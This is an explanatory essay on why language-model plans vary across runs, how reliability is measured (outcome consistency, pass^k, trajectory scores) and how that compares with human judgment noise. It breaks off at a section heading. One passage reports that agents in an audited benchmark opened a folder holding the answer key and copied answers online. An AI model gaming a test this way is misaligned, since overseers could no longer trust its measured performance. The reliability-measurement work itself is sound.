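# Should an AI that gives different plans on repeated runs be trusted less than a human who might do the same?

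## The question and why a language model's answers vary

A language model is a program that answers a prompt by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Companies use these models to plan work and increasingly to carry it out. A model given the same planning request twice will often produce two different plans. People also decide the same case differently on different days, but this is much harder to detect.

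Suppose a firm must move its customer database to a new server over a weekend. It writes a prompt that describes both servers and the hours available, and asks a model for a plan, meaning a sequence of actions for moving the records. The firm submits the prompt five times. Each submission starts a separate run, which is a complete attempt with no memory of the others. Three runs give plan A, which copies the records, checks the copy, and then switches customers to the new server. One run gives plan B, which switches customers over in stages. One gives plan C, which deletes the old records before anyone has checked the copy. The firm also has an engineer, who recommended plan A when a manager asked in March how to do such a move, and plan B when asked in September.

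One reaction is that a system with no settled plan has not earned trust. A manager may approve plan A, but a fresh run on Saturday morning may follow a different plan. We expect a competent professional to have a method, and reasons for it that still hold next week. One of the five runs would also have risked the firm's records by relying on an unchecked copy.

The opposite reaction is that the firm is penalizing the model for being easy to test. The engineer's answer also changed, but nobody at the firm thought less of the engineer for it, and most likely nobody noticed. Employers seldom ask the same person the same question twice, and they can hardly get an independent second answer when they do, because the person remembers the last time.

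How much weight either reaction deserves depends partly on where the model's variation comes from.

### From a prompt to a plan

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give it in its usual form, where y is a token's score and T is the temperature:

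probability of token i = exp(y_i / T) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(y_j / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the plan so far reads "Step 1:" and, for simplicity, only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
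|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Split | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Delete | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The scores are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the highest-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding.

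Developers deliberately leave some randomness in how a model chooses words. Banks (2026), in *AI Will Never Give the Same Answer Twice*, explains that always choosing the most likely word produces flat, repetitive text. Banks adds that temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, matters only where there is a real choice. In Banks's example, a model asked for the tallest mountain in the world answers Everest every time because no other token is nearly as likely. A migration plan, by contrast, has many points where several continuations are reasonable.

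Users of the newest models often cannot turn off the randomness. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings, and some values return an error. OpenAI has had a similar restriction, and a developer's post in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message from a model that accepted only the default temperature of 1.

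A single sampled token can shape the rest of the plan because every token becomes part of the input for the next one. If the model samples "Delete" after "Step 1:", it computes all later scores from a text that already begins with a deletion, so the most likely continuations are those that fit one. A later sentence may still revise the plan, but the deletion step remains in the input.

The effect is stronger in an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) explains that a changed token may be part of a tool call, which determines what the agent observes next and so affects every later step. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that an agent's runs can diverge even without sampling, when a search or a database returns something slightly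 different. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per question.

Two runs can also take the same actions in the same order but differ in the details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order in which an agent calls its tools from the arguments it passes to them. For example, two runs of plan A might both copy, check and switch, but one might check every record while the other checks a sample of a hundred.

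### Why answers differ even at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. In practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI research company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large open model at temperature zero. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

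The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 has the same result. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1238, which rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, although the true sum was zero. A model's scores are computed with an enormous number of such additions.

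Rounding makes the answer change from one run to the next only if the order of the additions changes. A shared server groups the prompts of many users into batches, and the software chooses the order partly by the size of the batch. The same prompt from the firm can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic on a busy afternoon than at night. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same numbers. This mostly rules out the explanation many engineers had assumed, that a graphics chip works on many parts of a sum at once and the parts finish in an unpredictable order.

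These differences are tiny, and they matter only where two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* in which one configuration assigned probabilities of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have", while another assigned 46.65% to "have" and 46.64% to "know". Greedy decoding therefore picks a different word in each case. They also found that, in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, early swaps like this led to different chains of thought, whose lengths differed by up to 9,000 tokens.

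*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often the swaps occur by running prompts through a very small open model, both alone and in a batch of 32. Across 32,640 token choices, the top choice changed 62 times (0.19%), always where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the prompts alone a second time changed nothing. At that rate, if the swaps were independent, a 500-token text would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one.

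Caching is another cause. An agent sends its whole transcript back to the server at every step, so servers save and reuse the intermediate results for the part they have already processed. Reuse can also change the order of the additions. *Same Request, Different Answer* isolated this effect on models small enough for a single consumer graphics card, using 80 multi-step tasks, greedy decoding and one request at a time. With reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token. With reuse on, the agent took a different path from the no-reuse version in 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and its number format. When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state before each attempt, the runs with reuse also repeated exactly. The output therefore depended on both the request and the results saved from earlier processing, which the user doesn't send and can't see.

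The remedy is to fix the order of the additions for each request, whatever else is in the batch and however much of the prompt comes from a cache. Engineers call this batch-invariant computation. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 of its Feynman texts were identical. The method is slower. In the company's test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the faster of its two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source serving program SGLang adopted the method. A competing program, vLLM, also offers it, but its *Batch Invariance* page still labels the feature a beta and says that it is off by default and may slow the server down.

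vLLM's version also covers runs at ordinary temperatures. The random draws in sampling come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and once the arithmetic is fixed, the same seed gives the same draws and the same text even at a temperature of 0.7. A firm that runs its own server could therefore make all five runs return one plan. A firm that buys access to someone else's server depends on what the provider has switched on.

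### Reproducible is not the same as correct

Suppose the firm fixes the seed and gets the same plan five times, perhaps plan C. Fixing the seed ensures that the software makes the same draw each time, but it doesn't change the model's probabilities, including whatever probability it gave to "Delete". A different seed, or a prompt with one word changed, could produce a different plan. The firm would have five copies of one run and would know less about the system than it did when the answers disagreed.

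Greedy decoding removes the dependence on the seed, but it returns whatever the model ranks highest, right or wrong. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models to widen the gap between their two leading tokens, whichever tokens those were. Swaps between the two fell by 35%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Mehta found that models behaved consistently but gave a wrong answer on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model.

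A change in the text doesn't necessarily make the result worse, either. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared answers to the same mathematics problems with caching on and off. Many of the texts differed, but average accuracy barely changed because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The run without caching was only a baseline, and the answer key determined which answers were correct. Likewise, the firm got plan A in three of five runs, but that doesn't prove plan A is right for this database.

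### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistency from correctness, which is to divide error into bias and variance. Bias, which here has nothing to do with prejudice, is the part of the error that stays the same on every attempt. Variance is the part that comes from answers differing between attempts. Suppose copying the database will take 10 hours, and three planners each estimate the time on five occasions.

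| Planner | Estimates (hours) | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Q | 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| R | 9, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Bias is the average estimate minus the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The mean squared error, which measures how far the estimates fall from the truth, equals the square of the bias plus the variance. P never changes its answer and is the worst of the three. Nobody could tell this from one estimate per planner, because an answer of 13 hours might be an unusually poor estimate from Q or a fairly ordinary one from R.

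The formula needs numbers, so it applies to plans only after someone scores them, but the distinction still holds. Plan C turned up in one run of five, and more runs will show roughly how often to expect it. Suppose, though, that a billing program writes to the old database every night and all five plans omit it. That omission is bias, which more runs would not expose. The firm would find it only by checking the plans against what it knows about its own systems.

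### What the firm is comparing

For someone in the firm's position, trust is a decision to delegate a particular task at particular stakes, which is narrower than a verdict on the model as a whole. The firm might let the model draft the plan for the engineer to read, but not let it run the commands unattended on Saturday night. It might allow even that if there were a tested backup in another building, because under plan C the firm would then lose a few hours instead of the customer records. The model deserves less trust than the engineer if the firm should give it fewer tasks, or add more checks, when the stakes are the same.

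To answer that, the firm has to compare the model's range of possible plans with the engineer's. The model's five runs are five draws from its range. The engineer's range includes the plans that the same person might have proposed that week after a bad night or after reading about another company's failed migration. Studies that show professionals the same case twice find that their judgments change. But the firm normally sees only one of the engineer's possible plans, and a single plan always looks settled. The model's plan would have looked settled too if the firm had run it once. Based on the five runs, there was a 60% chance that the firm would then have seen plan A and not plan C.

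The engineer may have learned something between March and September that made plan B the better choice, and changing plans for that reason is no fault. The model had no new information between runs. Two answers are also too few to show how much the engineer's plans vary. If the engineer had a one-in-five chance of proposing plan C on any given occasion, two consultations would miss it 64% of the time. The engineer's two answers are equally consistent with plans that vary as widely as the model's and with a person who would never delete a record before checking the copy.

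## Measuring how much an AI system varies

The firm's five runs showed that the model's plans for this migration vary, but they gave only a rough idea of how often plan C would come up and no information about how the model would plan other jobs. To learn more, the firm has to repeat many tasks under fixed conditions and compare the runs in several respects.

### Setting up the runs

The firm starts by fixing and recording the test conditions: the exact version of the model, its settings, any standing instructions, the tools the agent can use, and the scaffold, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. If a supplier updates any of these partway through the test, the earlier and later runs come from different systems and shouldn't go into one sample.

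Every run also needs the same starting state. An agent that moves records changes the database, so a second run on the same copy would begin with the job partly done. The firm should restore a test copy before each run and delete files and notes from earlier attempts. It should also audit the scaffold. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of test results, lists the faults found in one such audit. Agents could open a folder that held the answer key, and some opened copies of the answers online. Every task with an Excel file failed because software was missing, which would have made any agent look consistently bad at spreadsheets.

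The tasks should resemble the work the firm means to delegate, and someone must be able to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Testing the model on twenty different migrations, a few of them with awkward features such as a billing program that writes to the old database at night, would show much more about it than running one migration fifty times. The answer key also needs checking, because an error in it can make an agent that does the right thing every time appear to fail every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of 50 airline tasks from a well-known benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known answers), because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

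The firm then runs each task K times, always from a fresh start. Most of the studies below used between five and ten runs. The load on a shared server can change a model's output, so it makes sense to include runs at the hours when the firm would use the system.

### What to record on each run

Two runs can differ in wording, the agent's actions, the order of those actions, cost, whether the task succeeds, and whether the agent breaks a rule. The firm should score each of these separately, because a system can be steady in one respect and erratic in another.

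Wording is the easiest to compare and usually matters least. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a system used at Adobe to search product documentation and answer questions about it. They asked 739 questions ten times each and compared every pair of answers to the same question. The average score was 0.49 out of 1 on BLEU, which counts the word sequences two texts share, and 0.90 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. BERTScores tend to be high even for loosely related texts, so directly judging whether two answers say the same thing is more informative. A second language model judged that 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs (about 24%) did not convey the same answer, far fewer than a comparison of the exact texts would have flagged.

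To compare actions, the firm writes each run as a list of steps, which researchers call a trajectory. Rabanser and colleagues score trajectories in two ways. The distributional measure ignores order and looks only at how often each type of action occurs. If P and Q are the shares of each action type in two runs, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P / M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q / M)

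distributional consistency = 1 − average JSD over all pairs of runs of a task, averaged over tasks

JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two runs use the same mix of actions and 1 when they have no action in common. The sequence measure does take order into account. It uses the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other:

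sequence consistency = 1 − average of (edit distance ÷ length of the longer list), over the same pairs and tasks

Suppose one run copies the records, checks the copy, switches the customers over and then deletes the old records. Another run copies, deletes, checks and switches. Both contain the same four actions, so the distributional score is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two edits, removing the deletion and reinserting it elsewhere, so the sequence score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The runs differ only in order, but the first is a safe migration and the second is plan C. A third run that skips the check but otherwise follows the safe order would have a distributional score of 0.86 and a sequence score of 0.75 against the first. Neither score reflects how much damage a difference could do.

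Neither measure covers the details of each action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* adds a score for the arguments an agent passes to its tools. For each step, it divides the number of argument settings that two runs share by the number of distinct settings across both. If one run checks all rows of the customer table and another checks only 100, they share one setting (the table) out of three, for a score of 0.33.

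To measure how much resource use varies, Rabanser and colleagues take each resource, such as time, money or tool calls, and divide its standard deviation across runs by its mean. They average these ratios and convert the average r to a score of exp(−r). On money alone, a job that costs $2 on average with a standard deviation of $1 would score exp(−0.5), or 0.61. They count only successful runs, because a run that crashes at the first step uses few resources simply because it stopped early.

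Rule violations need their own column because an agent can break a rule while completing a task. ShellBench, a recent benchmark that grades the two separately, tested 12 models on 100 everyday office tasks. The best model completed 62.5% of them, and 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check, according to *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026). Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have an excellent average. They used a language model to look for violations, which can make mistakes. For a hard limit, meaning an action that must not occur on any run, such as deleting the only copy of a record, the firm can often check the database's log instead.

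### Outcome consistency, pass@k and pass^k

Whether a task succeeds is usually what the firm cares about most. Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. If p is the share of runs on which a task succeeds, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0) scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p) and never exceeds 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

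These figures are best taken from the version of the paper published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Princeton University explains that an early preprint divided by the wrong quantity. As a result, every task that succeeded on some runs and failed on others got a negative score, which the software then set to zero. A task that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded three times in five.

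Two other measures summarize a system's success over several runs of each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share solved in all k. Pass@k rises with k and pass^k falls, so neither means much unless k is given. A team that has more than k runs of a task can average over every possible set of k runs. If the system solved a task in c of n runs, the task's contribution to pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With five successes in six runs and k = 4, that is 5/15, or one third.

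Two systems can both succeed on 80% of runs in different ways. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each run.

| | Fixed system | Scattered system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| pass@5 | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 0.8⁵ = 33% |

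A single run of each task would give both systems about the same score, but the firm would treat them differently. It could find out which tasks the fixed system fails and keep those for the engineer. With the scattered system, no task is safe to hand over unchecked, though a failed attempt is worth repeating.

An agent that always fails gets the same outcome consistency score as one that always succeeds. On the Princeton dashboard, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeded 16.7% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, above the 0.69 of an agent that succeeded 66.5% of the time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, deals with this by splitting the cases on which every run gives the same verdict into the share where every run is correct (pass^k) and the share where every run gives the same wrong verdict.

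Measuring consistency separately from success matters in practice, because most of an agent's consistent results can be failures. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks on every run, 35 on only some runs, and 83 on none. Its results were the same across all eight runs on 73% of the tasks, but its pass^8, the share of tasks it solved on every run, was only 8%.

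### How far five runs can mislead

With only five runs, the observed success rate of a task can be well off its true rate, and this makes systems look more consistent than they are. Write p for the true rate and q for the rate observed in K runs. On average q equals p, but it scatters around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/K. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

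average of (2q − 1)² = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The last term is the amount by which the test overstates outcome consistency. For the scattered system with K = 5, it is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.128, so the measured consistency would be about 0.49 when the true figure is 0.36. A system with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would score 0.2 on average. Using ten runs instead of five would halve the error.

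The error is easy to remove from an average over many tasks by replacing each reported score x from K runs with 1 − (1 − x) × K/(K − 1), which is correct on average. For the scattered system this gives 1 − 0.512 × 1.25 = 0.36. Princeton University does not apply such a correction because its score is meant to describe the runs it observed. The uncorrected score is fine for comparing agents that all had five runs, but it is a poor guide to how they would behave over hundreds of runs, and it makes a study with five runs look better than a study with ten.

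The rate of a plan seen only once is even harder to estimate. The firm saw plan C once in five runs, which gives an estimate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 0.5% to 72%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the firm would see plan C at least once in five runs only 2.5% of the time. If it were just under 72%, the firm would see plan C no more than once about 2.5% of the time. From five runs, the firm therefore can't tell whether plan C is very rare or the model's most common plan. Twenty occurrences in 100 runs would narrow the range to between 13% and 29%.

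The total score on a large benchmark is much steadier than individual results, so it can make a system seem more consistent than it is. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, two separate sessions of 512 runs had 103 and 97 successes. The scattered system would also score close to 80% every time on a benchmark of a thousand tasks, although nobody could predict its result on any one of them.

### Rewording the prompt

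The last step is to repeat the exercise with paraphrased prompts, because the firm's staff won't phrase a request the same way each time. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five new versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They divided the success rate on the new versions by the success rate on the originals and capped the result at 1. Scores on the Princeton dashboard range from 0.76 to 0.96. Most agents scored higher on a separate test in which the researchers made tools time out or return errors, with nine of the 15 scoring 0.99 or more.

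A ratio of averages can hide changes in individual results. If new wording turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the ratio is still 1. Someone also has to read the paraphrases, because a version that drops a detail is a different task, and the agent would be right to respond differently.

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, propose a test that compares the runs themselves. It needs several runs of the original prompt and several of the reworded one, and a measure of how similar two trajectories are, from 0 to 1. The quantity to compute is

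(average similarity among original runs) + (average similarity among reworded runs) − 2 × (average similarity between an original run and a reworded run)

Suppose runs with the original wording have an average similarity of 0.7 to one another, and so do runs with the new wording. If the average similarity between the two groups is also 0.7, the result is 0, and the new wording has added nothing to the existing variation. If it is only 0.4, the result is 0.6, and the wording has changed what the agent does. A firm that ran each version once would see two different plans in both cases and couldn't tell whether the wording had made a difference.

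Raj and colleagues applied this to agents that write software, transform data and call functions. They also changed the tasks without changing what they required, for example by renaming functions in the code or reordering the columns of a database. Agents that handled new wording well often failed under these changes. A firm moving a database would probably worry more about an agent's sensitivity to column order than its sensitivity to wording.

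### What the studies found

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customers who want bookings changed or refunded, and an attempt succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The dashboard's figures for four of the agents show that the measures are only loosely connected. The column of corrected scores uses the adjustment for five runs given above.

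| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Corrected for five runs | Mix of actions | Order of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 66.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The most accurate of the four agents also has the most consistent results, but the steps it takes to reach them vary more than those of the two agents in the middle. All 15 agents scored higher for consistency in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. An agent tends to use the same kinds of tools each time but in a different order.

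Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all the models. That seems a little harsh for the better agents. A system with 80% accuracy whose failures were scattered randomly across tasks would score 0.36, and the best agent's corrected score is 0.81, so most of its failures fall on tasks that it fails regularly. More troubling, accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while their overall reliability score, which combines consistency with robustness and with how well an agent predicts its own success, rose only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, so its runs can differ in more ways.

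*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* looked more closely at agents' actions. Its author, Abel Yagubyan, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, 1,140 runs in all. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. The sequence of tools was similar from run to run, with an average consistency score of 0.87, but the arguments passed to those tools varied more, scoring 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word. Argument consistency was 0.52 on vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 on clearly specified ones. The choice of model had no clear effect on this score, so a firm may gain more from a precise prompt than from changing supplier. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and there were only four vague tasks,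 so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The Adobe study measured variation in a product that people use, with ten runs for each question. A run counts as a hit if it finds the documentation page that answers the question. On average, 61.5% of runs were hits. The system found the page on all ten runs for 50.9% of questions, on some runs for 18.5%, and on none for 30.6%. If every question had had the same 61.5% chance on each run, all ten runs would have found the page for fewer than 1% of questions. The system is therefore much closer to the fixed type than to the scattered type. A hit is not the same as a correct answer, since a reply can be right because of another page or wrong despite finding the expected one.

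Gupta and colleagues traced where pairs of runs that gave different answers first diverged. In 44% of pairs, the runs diverged during the search for documents, and the most common single cause was the number of searches the agent launched at the start. Only 18% of pairs followed the same route and then differed in the text of the answer, although 185 of these pairs contained flatly contradictory claims. Yagubyan similarly found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps. Much of the variation in an agent's answers seems to begin early, when it decides how to approach the task.

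### Whether capability makes the measurement unnecessary

One might object that inconsistency is a temporary problem that will disappear as models improve, without anyone having to track it, because a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent.

The objection has some mathematical support. If a system's average success rate is a, its true outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is the score it gets if its chance of success is the same on every task. At 80% accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 98%, it must be at least 0.92.

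Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only when accuracy is perfect. They argue that models are still far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models reach perfect accuracy, two that are equally accurate can differ as much as the fixed and the scattered system do. They add that a model can do well on a benchmark and then fail when a user rephrases the request.

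Models that almost always answer very easy questions correctly can still be inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google DeepMind in November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short prompts, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model passes a family on the strict score only if it answers all four versions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt and solved every family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score.

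The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of families, because 0.978 to the 16th power is 0.70. Most of its errors must therefore cluster in a small number of families. It had the highest accuracy and the highest strict score, which fits the view that the two improve together. It was still unreliable on about one family in thirteen, and those families can't be identified from its 97.8% accuracy. For systems this accurate, outcome consistency can vary only a little, so pass^k with a large k is the more useful number.

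### How the test conditions affect the figures

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which removes most of the variation between runs. The remaining variation may be small. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a paper on evaluating sign language translation, reports that repeated calls with greedy decoding returned identical text between 98% and 99.96% of the time, with more differences in longer outputs. An agent writes far more text over a whole task, so its runs still diverge, but probably less than at an ordinary temperature. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may overstate the reliability users would get.

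The temperature setting also complicates comparisons between models. Six of the 15 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their temperature couldn't be adjusted, so the researchers left them on their default settings. Some of the newer models were therefore tested with the random draw and many older ones without it, which could hide part of the improvement over time. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1 throughout because most people run these models that way. The firm should test at the setting it will use on Saturday night.

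The benchmarks are narrow. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes pass^k by almost four percentage points. GAIA's agents browse the live web, where a page can change between two runs, so some of the variation may not come from the models. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might have produced different results. *Humanity's First Exam* involves no tools or long tasks, so it can't test whether an agent goes wrong at step 30 of 40. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the exam's 544 prompts include an image and that misreading images accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Those failures have little bearing on a text-based migration plan.

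The way Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts also pushes the scores down. They tried each candidate question four times on five models and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. Suppose models sometimes fail 50 of 1,000 everyday questions. An exam made up of those 50 would be a good way to compare models, but its failure rate would be up to 20 times the rate across all 1,000. The 85.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often the top models can be trusted with simple questions in general. The selection also affects models unevenly, because the five used for filtering date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may fail on different questions.

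The people who checked the questions also made mistakes. Faisal reports that each original question stayed in only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If a rater's errors were independent, a rater with that average would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. But human errors may well cluster as the models' do, and accuracy on single attempts doesn't show how often the same person would get the same question right again.

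## Measuring how much a person varies on the same task

A firm can send a model the same prompt ten times in an afternoon, but a person remembers their last answer. Researchers therefore have to wait a long time before repeating a task with a person, and disguise it somewhat. As a result, there is less evidence on people, and it takes longer to collect.

### How to ask a person twice

In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen list three conditions for a fair retest. A person must judge the same task at least twice, must not remember the first judgment when making the second, and must not have learned anything significant in between. They add that these conditions rarely hold outside a carefully designed experiment.

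To measure how much people vary on the same task, one experiment had seven experienced software professionals attend three sessions about a month apart. In each session, they estimated how many hours each of 20 programming tasks would take them. Six tasks appeared in two of the sessions, at different places in the order. The researchers assumed that nobody would recognize the repeats among the 48 other tasks.

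In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints that the examiner had already compared about seven months earlier. They did not mention that the pairs were repeats, and they withheld the first-round results until the retest was over so that no examiner could learn from a mistake.

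To measure how much a person varies, the information has to stay the same too. Newell (2021), in *Daniel Kahneman on the Problem Thornier Than Cognitive Bias*, reports an example from an interview with Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment. A fingerprint examiner who sees only the print and calls it a match one day and inconclusive on another shows noise. If the examiner changes the decision after hearing that ballistics evidence points elsewhere, Kahneman calls that bias. A change prompted by new information, whether justified or not, doesn't show how much the person varies on the same evidence.

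The firm could test its engineer by writing briefs for a dozen migrations, mixing them into the engineer's ordinary planning work, and bringing them back three months later with the company names and dates changed to disguise them. A colleague who doesn't know which briefs are repeats would then score the plans. Because a reworded brief is a slightly different prompt, some of the change in the plans may come from the wording. The firm should therefore give the model both versions as well, to keep the comparison fair.

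### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should agree, and they distinguish three kinds. Level noise is the difference between people's average judgments, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when a generally lenient judge is harsh on burglars. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

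Suppose the engineer and a colleague each estimate the hours for a small migration and a large one in March, then estimate both again in September.

| | Small, March | Small, September | Large, March | Large, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 9 | 11 | 21 | 19 |
| Colleague | 19 | 17 | 19 | 21 |

The engineer averages 15 hours and the colleague 19, so each is 2 hours away from their joint average of 17. This is level noise, with a variance of 2², or 4. If the two people differed only in level, the colleague would be 4 hours higher on both jobs, but the colleague averages 8 hours more on the small job and the same on the large one. Each person's average for each job is therefore 2 hours away from what level alone predicts. This is pattern noise, again with a variance of 4. Each estimate is also 1 hour away from that person's own average for that job, which is occasion noise, with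 a variance of 1. The three variances add up to 9, which is the average squared distance between each of the eight estimates and the average for its job.

Rerunning a model tests one judge on one case, so the variation it shows corresponds only to occasion noise. Level and pattern noise correspond to differences between models. For example, another supplier's model might plan more cautiously in general (level noise) or only when the database is large (pattern noise). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes a rerun with the same prompt and settings as "the direct computational analogue" of testing a person again. But a model's variation comes from sources such as sampling, rounding and unannounced updates, while a person's comes from sources such as mood and tiredness.

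Many figures about human inconsistency mix the three kinds of variation. Econlib, an economics website, repeats an example from the book in which 47 judges considering the same burglary recommended sentences ranging from 30 days to five years. Because the survey compared different judges, the range doesn't show how much one judge would vary if given the case 47 times. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance and the rest is noise. That noise includes differences in how generous managers are. Neither figure can be compared with the variation across one model's runs.

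### How often professionals repeat their own judgments

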